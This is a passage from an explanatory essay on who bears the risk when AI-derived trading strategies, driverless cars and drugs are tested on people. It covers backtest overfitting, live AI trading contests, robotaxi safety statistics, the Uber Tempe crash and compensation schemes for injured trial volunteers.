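An investor can allow for all this only by knowing how many strategies were tried, which sellers rarely report. The paper compares the omission to an old fraud. A forecaster emails 10,240 people, telling half that the market will rise next month and half that it will fall. The forecaster then drops everyone who got the wrong forecast and repeats the process each month with the rest. After ten months, ten people have received ten correct forecasts in a row and may hand over their savings.

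When an AI agent proposes a trading strategy, even an honest seller may not know how many others were tried first. The agent may have discarded hundreds, or taken the strategy from a website whose author had already discarded others. A language model's training text also describes which shares rose and which companies collapsed, so a backtest on those years is partly a test of memory. The same kind of selection inflates the scores of drug candidates, but a drug designer can run a new laboratory experiment, while nobody can rerun the 2008 financial crisis to test a trading strategy.

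### What live trading adds

A strategy fixed in advance cannot have been fitted to prices that arrive later. Bailey and colleagues praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of prices. Traders can do the same privately by recording imaginary trades. This puts no money at risk and will reveal many strategies that succeeded in backtests by chance, so a sponsor that goes straight from a backtest to investing customers' savings is often running an avoidable test on people.

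Only live trading tests a strategy, its software and the market's response together. A large order can push up the price the buyer pays, and at a bad moment there may be nobody to sell to. An AI agent can also misread an instruction. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a bot that an OpenAI employee set up with $50,000 and told to "make no mistakes". Within three days, it tried to send a stranger a small cryptocurrency tip and instead sent its entire holdings, which it valued at about $250,000. A backtest of its investments would not have revealed that problem.

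Live trading can take years to show whether a strategy works. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is 1, which is very good, its expected result takes about four years to reach two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If the ratio is 0.5, it takes about 16 years.

Adding investors would not shorten the wait for evidence. A thousand investors who follow one strategy for a year all get much the same return, so they provide about as much evidence as one, unlike patients in a drug trial, who each provide a separate outcome. A sponsor can therefore learn nearly everything about the strategy from a small account of its own. The main exception is how the strategy performs with very large sums, which the sponsor can learn by increasing the stake gradually.

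### Who puts up the money

In October 2025 the AI lab Nof1 ran such a test with its own money. In its contest Alpha Arena, which Nof1 described in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, it gave leading language models $10,000 each to trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without human intervention. Nof1 argued that models memorise the answers to fixed tests, so only a live market could test them properly.

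ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the balances after 16 days. Qwen3 Max had $12,231 and DeepSeek $10,489, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok and GPT-5 had between $4,126 and $5,799. About $42,300 of the original $60,000 was left. The contest website showed somewhat worse figures, and Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports that GPT-5 lost 63 percent rather than 59.

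The ranking is almost worthless as a measure of skill, because an annual Sharpe ratio estimated from 16 days of trading has a standard error of nearly 5, and luck alone could have put any of the models first. The size of the losses is more informative, since a trader who loses more than half an account in two weeks was taking very large risks. All six models are at least a year old. Nof1's founder called the event a stress test and, according to Benzinga's *ChatGPT Lost 63% Trying To Trade Crypto*, planned another round with more statistical rigour. The sponsor lost about $17,700, all of it its own money, so no saver lost anything.

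The Hong Kong investor Samathur Li Kin-kan supplied the money for an earlier test, which Insurance Journal's *Going to Court Over Losses When Robot Is to Blame* (2019) describes from court filings. Over lunch in Dubai in 2017, Raffaele Costa of the investment firm Tyndaris told Li about K1, a system that would gauge investors' mood from news and social media and trade on it without human help. Costa later shared simulations showing double-digit returns. Li let K1 manage $2.5 billion, made up of $250 million of his own cash and the rest borrowed from Citigroup.

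Live trading began in December 2017. On 14 February 2018, K1 placed an order for $1.5 billion of contracts that would gain if the S&P 500 share index rose. Bad inflation figures pushed the index down 1.4 percent, which triggered an automatic sale, and the account lost $20.5 million. The index recovered within hours. Because Li was trading with borrowed money, the 1.4 percent fall cost him about 8 percent of his cash in a day.

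Li's company stopped the trading after losing about $22 million. Tyndaris sued it for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and the company counterclaimed for its losses, arguing that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI-powered investments* (2019), Tyndaris had described K1 as extensively tested, both on past data and live. The two sides disputed how thorough the tests were and whether K1 was supposed to set its own limit on losses. The founder of 42.cx, the developer, said K1 was never designed to do that. His firm supplied signals about investors' mood, and Tyndaris decided how to act on them.

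The parties settled in May 2020, according to Collyer Bristow's *How has AI impacted litigation?* (2025), so no court ruled on these questions. Tyndaris expected its tester to pay a fee, whereas sponsors of drug trials pay healthy volunteers to take a new drug. Some firms are more careful. The head of Aspect Capital told reporters in 2019 that the firm was experimenting with AI strategies before using them to invest clients' money.

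Ordinary customers can now run such tests themselves. In May 2026 the American broker Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents to a separate trading account. The customer can approve each trade or let the agent act alone. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have opened these accounts. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* states that customers "assume all risk" for the agent's trades and that Robinhood does not guarantee the agent's output is accurate or suitable. Finder compared the terms of five American platforms that offer AI trading, and all five leave the risk of investment decisions with the customer.

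Robinhood has also asked its own staff to try an unreleased agent. Hans Jonas, who wanted a company's scientists to volunteer before anyone else, might have approved. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, refusing will not affect anyone's job. But the employees trade with their own money and bear any losses, even though the setting that makes the agent ask before trading may not work during the test. Robinhood could have funded small accounts and kept the gains and losses, as Nof1 did. Employees might watch an agent less closely with the company's money, but sparing them the losses seems worth that drawback.

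### What sellers owe investors

Investor-protection law puts part of the burden on sellers, mainly through duties they must meet before anyone loses money. In the United States, an investment adviser has a fiduciary duty to serve clients' interests with care and disclose conflicts of interest. A broker who recommends an investment to an ordinary customer must reasonably believe it is in the customer's best interest, given their age, savings and ability to bear a loss. This rule builds on an older duty to recommend only suitable investments. Advisers and brokers must also disclose important facts about risks and fees.

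Suppose a broker recommends that a 64-year-old put her whole $200,000 pension pot into an AI strategy with one good year of backtests. He has probably broken his duty even if the strategy makes money, because he had no good reason to think it was right for her. If he instead suggests investing $5,000 and explains the risk honestly, she bears the loss if the strategy fails, because his duties protect her only from bad selling.

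Herbert Smith Freehills' *High Court dismisses mis-selling claim and clarifies standard of care* describes an English judgment that used the test for medical consent to decide which investment risks an adviser must explain. The adviser must explain a risk if a reasonable person in the client's position would probably consider it significant, or if the adviser knows that this client would. By that standard, a seller should disclose how many strategies it tried. Few clients would follow the mathematics, but most would understand being told that the seller tested 1,000 versions and that the best of 1,000 useless ones would have looked as good.

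The American duties apply only when somebody gives advice or makes a recommendation. Robinhood's terms treat every decision as the customer's own. That is reasonable in one of Robinhood's examples, where a customer tells an agent to buy $100 of a particular stock whenever its price falls 2 percent. In another, the customer asks for a portfolio of little-known companies in the AI supply chain, and the agent picks the shares. It is much harder to regard that choice of shares as the customer's decision.

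Robinhood's terms alone cannot settle who is responsible for an AI agent that a customer brings to the platform. LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at Husch Blackwell, finds it unresolved whether such an agent legally gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is the agent's developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool. In June 2026 Foster and Sherman (2026) and six other Democrats in Congress asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American market regulator, what protections investors have. A writer at elmerdata.ai could find no public reply two weeks after their deadline of 31 July. FINRA, the brokers' own regulator, says in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that its existing rules still apply when firms use AI, but this doesn't settle who is responsible when the agent is the customer's.

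Insurance covers little of what investors lose when a trading strategy fails. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation covers up to $500,000 per customer if a broker fails and assets go missing. As Finder points out, it does not cover a fall in an investment's value or losses from bad advice.

### How losing money differs from being injured

A financial test can be much safer than a drug trial. A customer who puts $1,000 into a separate account, without borrowing, can lose at most $1,000. A first-in-human trial also starts with a small dose, but nobody can guarantee a limit on the harm. Investors can also share losses. One hundred investors can split a $100,000 loss at $1,000 each, but trial volunteers cannot divide one person's liver failure among themselves.

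Lost money can also be repaid in full, which is a good reason to require less advance review for a small trading test than for a drug trial, provided that somebody will actually repay losses caused by wrongdoing. A promise to refund every loss would go too far, because investors who kept the gains would have a strong incentive to choose the riskiest strategy. A sponsor can avoid this problem by funding the account and taking both the gains and the losses.

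But these advantages disappear when people risk money they cannot spare. Li lost about 9 percent of the cash he had put in and could afford lawyers to try to recover it. A 64-year-old who loses her pension savings may lose her home or put off medical treatment, and she has few working years left to rebuild them. Repayment after a four-year lawsuit may come too late. Borrowing also removes the cap on losses, and Robinhood warns its employees that they can lose more than they invested.

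Losses can also spread to people who never took part. If thousands of agents run on the same model and sell on the same news, they can push down the price for everyone else who has to sell that day. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Sets Regulatory Framework for AI and Onchain Markets*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins doubts that AI needs an entirely new set of rules but thinks the speed at which its errors could spread through the financial system is new.

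Automated trading caused losses for investors well before language models existed. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, a remedy that isn't available in medicine. But they cancelled only trades at prices at least 60 percent away from earlier levels, so an investor who had sold at 40 percent below the earlier level bore the loss.

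## Engineering designs tested among bystanders

A machine that fails in public can kill bystanders, so engineers do most of their early testing with nobody nearby. They simulate a design, then load its parts on a test stand until something breaks. They also build in a safety margin. American rules require an aircraft's structure to withstand one and a half times the greatest load expected in service. When Boeing bent the wings of a 777 test airframe upwards in 1995, they broke at 1.54 times that load. Test pilots fly a new aircraft before passengers do, and regulators certify it in stages.

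These methods suit many designs that come from AI. In June 2024 LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, successfully fired a small printed copper rocket engine on a test stand in England. The company's software, Noyron, designed the engine without an engineer drawing it. Unlike a chatbot, Noyron applies physics and engineering rules that people have coded. An explosion would have destroyed the engine and perhaps the stand. Engineers could raise the pressure in further copies until one burst, to learn how wide the safety margin is without endangering anyone.

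Testing a part until it breaks is especially useful when software has searched thousands of shapes for the lightest one. As with drug candidates, the search favours shapes that the simulation overrates, so the chosen part may be too thin where the simulation underestimated the loads.

Test stands are much less useful when a machine's safety depends on how people behave around it. Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification in 2017, but two later crashed, killing 346 people, partly because Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract a faulty automatic control. Cars are even harder to test in isolation because they share the road with children, cyclists and drunk drivers.

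AI does the driving in an automated driving system, but people, not AI, proposed the system and decided to build it. It belongs here because it raises the same question of who bears the risk. Its developer can find some faults only by running it near people it may injure, most of whom are bystanders.

Developers can screen designs in simulation before testing them among bystanders. Waymo, a driverless taxi company, reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but human drivers had caused these crashes, and software may make mistakes that people don't.

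### How many miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. Its benchmark was the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

Suppose that a driverless system is exactly as dangerous as human drivers, and call its death rate λ. If deaths occur independently, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−λn). To be 95 percent confident that the system is no worse than human drivers, we need a distance so long that a system this dangerous would have only a 5 percent chance of completing it without a death. We therefore set e^(−λn) equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

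**n = −ln(0.05) / λ = 2.996 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles**

Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. A system worse than human drivers would be less likely than they are to drive that far without a fatality.

The test also fails many good systems:

| System's true death rate | Expected deaths in 275 million miles | Chance of no deaths |
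|---|---|---|
| Same as human drivers | 3.0 | 5% |
| Half | 1.5 | 22% |
| One fifth | 0.6 | 55% |
| One tenth | 0.3 | 74% |

A system twice as safe as human drivers would therefore fail about four times in five. A developer can keep testing after a death, but the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles with one death and 578 million with two. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent requires about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the system is about as dangerous as human drivers. Researchers would stop a drug trial long before that many deaths.

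*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates of this kind rely on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for fleets with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the figure of 275 million miles, which doesn't use the bell curve, and it matters little when there are 96 deaths.

Injury rates can be tested much sooner because injuries are more common than deaths. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same formula requires only about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock conclude that, at least for deaths, test driving alone cannot show that a system is safe enough before the public uses it, so developers also need other kinds of evidence.

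### The record of driverless taxis

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) reports more than 220 million through March, so at that pace the fleet probably passed 275 million in July.

Waymo has not passed the test, however, because people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a row of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August 2026 in which another car struck the man before he hit the Waymo. The human rate of 1.09 includes deaths that drivers could not have prevented, so anyone who leaves such deaths out for Waymo must also leave them out for human drivers.

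The national rate is a rough benchmark in other ways too. It includes motorways and motorcycles, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, and divides the total by the miles driven by all vehicles. A simple count for one fleet includes every death in a crash involving that fleet but divides by the fleet's miles alone, which makes the fleet look worse than it is. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven enough miles to produce a statistically significant result on deaths.

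The evidence on injuries is much stronger. By Waymo's count, its cars were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, while human drivers would have been in about 58 over the same distance in the same places. The pedestrian figures matter most to bystanders. Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93 for human drivers. Waymo takes its crash counts from reports that federal regulators require, and it publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

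Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They read crash descriptions and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68 percent lower than that of human drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo, over roughly 50 million driverless miles, and 4.06 for human drivers.

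According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix but only 35 percent lower in San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The San Francisco figures may differ partly because the institute also counted crashes without injuries, and because Waymo adjusts its human benchmark for the districts where its cars drive most.

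None of this shows that driverless cars in general are safe. Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the vehicles they studied, and Quartz notes that the cars in Waymo's data drove only on city roads the company had mapped in advance. Waymo also pools miles from many versions of its software, so the record is weaker evidence about an update released this week.

Faults still emerge on public roads. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several had driven past ramp closures into construction sites, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026). A software fault can put every car in the fleet at risk of the same mistake, whereas a human driver who misreads a barrier endangers the people at one site. The company can also correct the whole fleet at once, which nobody can do with human drivers.

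### A death in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental Uber car travelling at 39 miles per hour hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had asked her to take part in a test. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such crashes, explained the causes in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

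The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. According to investigation documents described by Fortune (2019), Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. With 1.2 seconds left, the system determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if doing so could only reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

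The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. Uber had originally put two people in each car but cut this to one in autumn 2017, which allowed it to run more test cars. Vasquez therefore had more to do and no colleague to notice that she was looking down. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely checked the video.

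Uber could have tested how its software handled jaywalking without putting the public at risk. Before the crash, it could have sent a simulated pedestrian, or a dummy on a closed track, across the road outside a crosswalk, and either test would probably have revealed the fault. After the crash, Uber simulated it with newer software, which recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That result is weak evidence that the new version was safe, because Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew what the software would face.

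Uber adopted precautions resembling the low first dose in a drug trial only after somebody had died. When it returned to public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and drove no faster than 25 miles per hour. By late 2019 it was still driving only a one-mile loop.

The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk as contributing factors, and noted that drugs may have impaired Herzberg's judgement. The road's design may also have misled her. There were signs against crossing, but a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. The city replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

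The NTSB does not assign legal blame. Prosecutors concluded in 2019 that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, and received three years of supervised probation.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they barely control fails. The term fits Vasquez only in part, since she could have put the phone away, and the NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But the agency also describes long periods of distraction as a typical effect of watching a machine that usually works. Uber should have expected this distraction and had far more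 power than Vasquez to prevent it.

### Cruise and Tesla

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked but hit her. It then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

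A careful human driver might also have hit her, but would probably not have driven on with her under the car. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It found the cars unsafe for public operation and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. In a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. The report, sent to the federal road safety regulator, had left out that the car dragged her. Regulators cannot stop a dangerous test in time if they rely on the sponsor to report its failures and the sponsor hides them.

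Driver-assistance software raises a similar problem, although the customer remains legally in charge. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle with two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Dillon Angulo was badly injured.

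Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's speed control. The plaintiffs replied that Tesla had let customers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent, and held Tesla liable to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

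Tesla described the steering function as a beta version and used data from customers' cars to improve its software, although it was selling a product and not running a test in the ordinary sense. The customers supplied the cars and supervised the steering. They had at least chosen Autopilot and read some warnings, while Benavides and Angulo, who had stopped at the roadside, had done neither.

### Engineering as a social experiment

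Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argue in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, that any engineering project is a social experiment. Engineers start without knowing everything about their materials or how people will use the result, and they learn the rest by watching it in use. Martin and Schinzinger accept that there is usually no control group and that engineers rarely choose who takes part, but they conclude that engineers still owe the public much of what medical researchers owe volunteers, including information and a chance to consent. When nobody can identify the people affected in advance, Martin and Schinzinger would accept consent by proxy from a group whose members have similar interests and face similar risks.

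If every footbridge is an experiment, though, the word gives little guidance about which projects need special care. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel uses it more narrowly, for technologies with so little experience behind them that nobody can readily assess their risks and benefits. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he proposes sixteen conditions for introducing them responsibly, which he groups under four principles from medical ethics:

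- **Avoiding harm:** there is no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge; those in charge monitor the risks, contain them, scale up gradually and are willing to stop; and they avoid locking society into the technology or making it less resilient.
- **Doing good:** people can reasonably expect a social benefit, and it is clear who is responsible for what.
- **Respecting autonomy:** those exposed are informed, can influence the experiment and can withdraw from it, and a democratically legitimate body has approved it.
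- **Justice:** hazards and benefits are fairly shared, vulnerable people are left out or get extra protection, and harm is reversed or compensated.

Uber's test in Tempe failed the first of these conditions, since a simulator could have exposed the fault. It also contained the risk poorly, because the company removed a second operator and a working emergency brake. Waymo's expansion from city to city does better on gradual scaling and monitoring. But no road test gives bystanders a realistic way to withdraw, since a pedestrian in San Francisco, for example, can avoid driverless cars only by staying off the streets.

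### Permits, public approval and lives saved

A city cannot ask every pedestrian for consent, and if each had a veto, nobody could drive at all. Legislatures already set rules that let newly licensed teenagers drive without each road user's agreement. This is the best argument for letting public authorities approve tests of new designs on public roads. It is convincing when the authorities know roughly how dangerous the activity is and voters can replace them if they judge badly.

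But a permit protects bystanders only if someone has examined the test. Arizona's governor had allowed automated vehicles by executive order in 2015, so Uber was acting lawfully. The order required that a person be able to direct the car if necessary, but companies did not have to apply for a permit, and no state official had to review how Uber would keep its operators attentive. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit an application explaining how they would keep operators attentive, and have experts review it before granting a permit.

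California did require permits, which is why it could suspend Cruise's. In August 2023, less than two months before the crash, the state's Public Utilities Commission voted 3 to 1 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, partly because the cars had got in the way of fire crews. By Martin and Schinzinger's standard, the city was a better proxy for the people exposed than commissioners appointed by the governor. But a city with a veto could refuse a service that was safer than human drivers, leaving its pedestrians at greater risk. A reasonable compromise would let the state decide but require it to answer the city's safety objections in public before it lets a service expand.

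Even in medicine, American rules allow some trials of emergency treatments on unconscious patients who cannot consent. Researchers must first consult the community and announce the trial publicly, and an ethics committee must approve it. This consultation does not count as consent. The rules also require that the treatment might directly benefit the patient, whereas Herzberg had no prospect of benefiting directly from the car that hit her.

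The other common justification is the number of lives saved. Waymo cites a RAND study that found introducing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. If a service halved the death rate, every billion miles that replaced human driving would prevent about five deaths. But its cars would still kill some people, including some who would have survived among human drivers.

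If this argument is based on total benefit, it is the consequentialist rule that few people accept for drug trials. A better version is based on each person's risk in advance. If driverless taxis make the streets safer for every pedestrian, nobody is sacrificed for the rest, and each pedestrian has a good reason to accept the cars even though nobody asked them. Waymo's record on pedestrian injuries supports this argument in the cities where it operates.

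The argument depends on the rides replacing human driving. At Waymo's reported injury rate, the number of injury crashes would rise only if its cars drove more than about five and a half miles for each human-driven mile they replaced. A robotaxi trip that replaces a walk, or that nobody would otherwise have taken, adds a small danger for other people on the street.

It also requires evidence that a developer cannot have at the start. In 2018 Uber could not show that its car was safer than a human driver, and the lives that automated cars might save years later did not make Herzberg any safer. A drug company in the same position would have to find volunteers. A developer of driving software cannot do that, but it can keep the added risk to bystanders close to zero by using trained and closely monitored operators, low speeds and working emergency brakes until the software's record justifies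 removing these safeguards. This makes testing slower and more expensive, and the sponsor can decide whether the result is worth the extra time and money.

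## Compensation and legal liability for harm

A test can injure someone even when nobody is careless. Suppose that Daniel, a healthy 30-year-old, joins the first human trial of an AI-designed pill. Animal studies showed no problems, the ethics committee reviewed the trial properly, and the doctors stopped dosing at the first bad blood test, but the pill still permanently damages his liver. His treatment costs $180,000, and he will lose $300,000 in earnings because he can no longer do heavy work. Who bears the $480,000 loss depends mostly on where the trial took place and what the sponsor promised beforehand.

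### Proving that someone was at fault

The ordinary legal route is a negligence suit, in which Daniel would have to prove that the researchers owed him a duty of care, that they breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. *Just compensation* (Henry, Larkin and Pike, 2015) reports a growing consensus that American researchers meet their duty if they follow the federal rules and satisfy the ethics committee. Daniel's researchers did both, so he would lose, and he and his health insurer would bear the whole cost.

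Negligence law is meant to make wrongdoers pay, so it works badly as protection for volunteers. Someone injured in a well-run trial is less likely to be compensated than someone injured in a careless one.

Volunteers who sue successfully have usually uncovered wrongdoing, such as fraud, a hidden conflict of interest or a misleading consent form. Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999, and his family's suit over such failings ended in a large settlement. Their lawyer, Alan Milstein, can choose his cases, and he says in Undark's *For Volunteers Harmed in Clinical Trials, an Imperfect Safety Net* (2023) that he generally succeeds with those he takes. Wendy Mariner, a health law scholar, told Undark that proving what caused an injury in a clinical trial is almost impossible.

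### A promise in the trial contract

A sponsor can also promise in advance to pay for injuries, whoever was at fault. David Peloquin, a lawyer who works for drug companies, told Undark that industry sponsors almost always agree to pay for some injuries. The company usually decides who qualifies and tends to pay in doubtful cases, but it covers only medical treatment. Daniel would need to show that the pill caused his injury, and the sponsor would then pay the $180,000 for his treatment but not the $300,000 in lost earnings.

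Universities sometimes buy similar cover. The University of York took out a policy for a vaccine trial described in *LEISH2b*. It pays if an injury probably resulted from the vaccine or a trial procedure, even without proof that the university was at fault.

A promise of compensation protects participants only if there is enough money to pay them. TeGenero, whose 2006 London trial put six men in intensive care, had insurance, but Janelle Winters (2026), in *A python's embrace?*, reports that the policy was capped at £2 million for the whole trial, or about £333,000 for each man. The company offered the men interim payments of £5,000 each if they accepted its arbitration process, and it became insolvent within months.

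Little is known about how often sponsors keep their promises to pay. A survey of drug companies in Japan, *High Rate of Awarding Compensation for Claims of Injuries*, found that they paid most claims. Henry and colleagues found no data showing that American sponsors reliably pay, and they cite critics who say insurers use vague wording to avoid paying.

### What the Declaration of Helsinki requires

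Under the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki, "appropriate compensation and treatment" for participants harmed by research "must be ensured", and study plans must describe the arrangements. In a history of the Declaration in *The Declaration of Helsinki Proposed Revisions 2024*, Resneck (2024) dates the requirement to the 2013 revision, nearly fifty years after the first version.

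The Declaration does not specify who must pay, how much is appropriate or whether fault matters. The 2016 guidelines from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences are more precise, calling for free treatment and compensation for lost wages regardless of fault. Neither document is law, so Daniel could not sue under either.

### How different countries pay

Many countries have turned the principle into law. Janelle Winters reports that 31 European countries introduced mandatory compensation between 2000 and 2012. The European Union's rules for drug trials now require every member state to have a system for compensating injured participants, through insurance, a guarantee or something equivalent.

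France has one of the more protective systems. The sponsor must compensate an injured participant unless it can prove that neither it nor anyone else involved in the trial was at fault. If it proves that, a public fund pays instead, so Daniel would be compensated either way if he could show that the trial injured him.

India publishes a formula. For a death, it multiplies a base of 800,000 rupees by a factor for age and another for how healthy the person was, then divides by 99.37. At 30, Daniel's age factor is 207.98, and healthy volunteers get the highest health factor, 4:

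**800,000 × 207.98 × 4 / 99.37 ≈ 6.7 million rupees**

Permanent total disability brings 90 percent of that amount, and partial disability brings a proportionate share. If doctors rated Daniel's disability at 40 percent, he would receive about 2.4 million rupees, or less than $30,000, and the sponsor would also have to provide his medical care. The formula is quick and predictable, but in this example the payment would cover less than a tenth of an American worker's lost earnings. The formula also gives a dying patient far less than a healthy volunteer, which seems fair only to people who measure the loss in years of life.

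New Zealand has a public scheme that compensates people for accidents without proof of fault, but it excludes trials run mainly for a manufacturer's benefit. Volunteers in the New Zealand phase 1 trial of rentosertib would therefore have depended on cover arranged by the sponsor. In China, where the drug was later tested, *Disparate compensation policies for research related injury* (Chingarande and Moodley, 2018) found no written policy on research injuries and no compensation without fault. Patients in the Chinese trials are better protected because the country's revised trial rules of 2020 make the sponsor responsible for treating trial injuries and compensating participants.

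### The United States in 2026

The United States still has no general federal duty to treat or compensate injured volunteers. For studies that carry more than minimal risk, federal rules require only that the consent form explain whether compensation or treatment is available. Rothstein (2025), in *Research Participant Bill of Rights*, confirms this. The FDA's consent rules (eCFR, *Informed Consent of Human Subjects*, current to June 2026) protect a volunteer's right to sue for negligence but do not require anyone to pay when no one was negligent.

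FDA guidance shows how little the rules require. A consent form may not state that the institution "can assume" no financial responsibility for treating an injury, because that sounds like a waiver of legal rights. But the form may make medical bills the responsibility of the volunteer or their health insurer, as long as it adds that the volunteer can still take legal action. For Daniel, who has nobody he could successfully sue, the two versions have the same practical effect.

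Some American institutions do more. The Department of Veterans Affairs treats people injured in its own research, and the University of Washington has run a no-fault scheme since 1979. The scheme offers up to $250,000 of care at the university's hospitals and $10,000 for other expenses, so Daniel would get his treatment but only a thirtieth of his lost earnings. But in a 2012 survey of 200 large research centres, nearly 60 percent did not guarantee any compensation.

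In 1973, the panel that reviewed the Tuskegee syphilis study recommended that every institution receiving federal research money be required to compensate injured participants. Other panels made similar recommendations, most recently in 2011. Daniel Wikler, a philosopher who worked for a 1982 panel, told Undark that scientific organisations had lobbied against the idea because they feared higher costs and delays.

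### The no-fault proposals

In *Recovering from Research*, Pike (2012) argued that the United States should replace lawsuits with a no-fault system. Three years later she developed the plan with Leslie Meltzer Henry and Megan Larkin. Every institution or company that tests on people would have to buy insurance or set money aside for injuries. A participant would have to prove that the injury would probably not have happened without the research, but not that anyone had made a mistake.

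A claim would start when a participant or the lead researcher reported a suspected injury to an administrator. The researcher would have seven days to give a first opinion on the cause. The participant could then submit evidence, and the administrator would decide within about 60 days. Henry and colleagues want administrators to lean in participants' favour, since participants know much less about the drug than the sponsor does.

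Daniel would receive free treatment and a disability payment. The payment would not depend on his income, partly because replacing each person's actual income would give sponsors a reason to recruit the poor. The payment might therefore fall short of his $300,000. If he accepted it, he would give up the right to sue over the injury. If he refused, he could ask for an independent expert at the sponsor's expense or go to court, where a participant who has been wronged could win much more.

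Henry and colleagues also considered a special court like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States, which is funded by a 75-cent tax on each vaccine. They rejected it because every buyer pays the same tax, so a manufacturer saves nothing by making its product safer. An institution that pays for injuries in its own research has a direct reason to prevent them. *The Quest for Compensation for Research-Related Injury in the United States* (2021) instead proposes spreading the cost among the groups that benefit from research. That would protect small institutions from one very expensive claim, but it would weaken their incentive to prevent injuries.

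### Whether it would cost too much

The available figures suggest that compensation itself costs little. Only eight people applied to the University of Washington's scheme in five years, although the university runs thousands of studies. Henry and colleagues cite an unnamed European country where 14 claims over nine years led to €43,000 in total payments.

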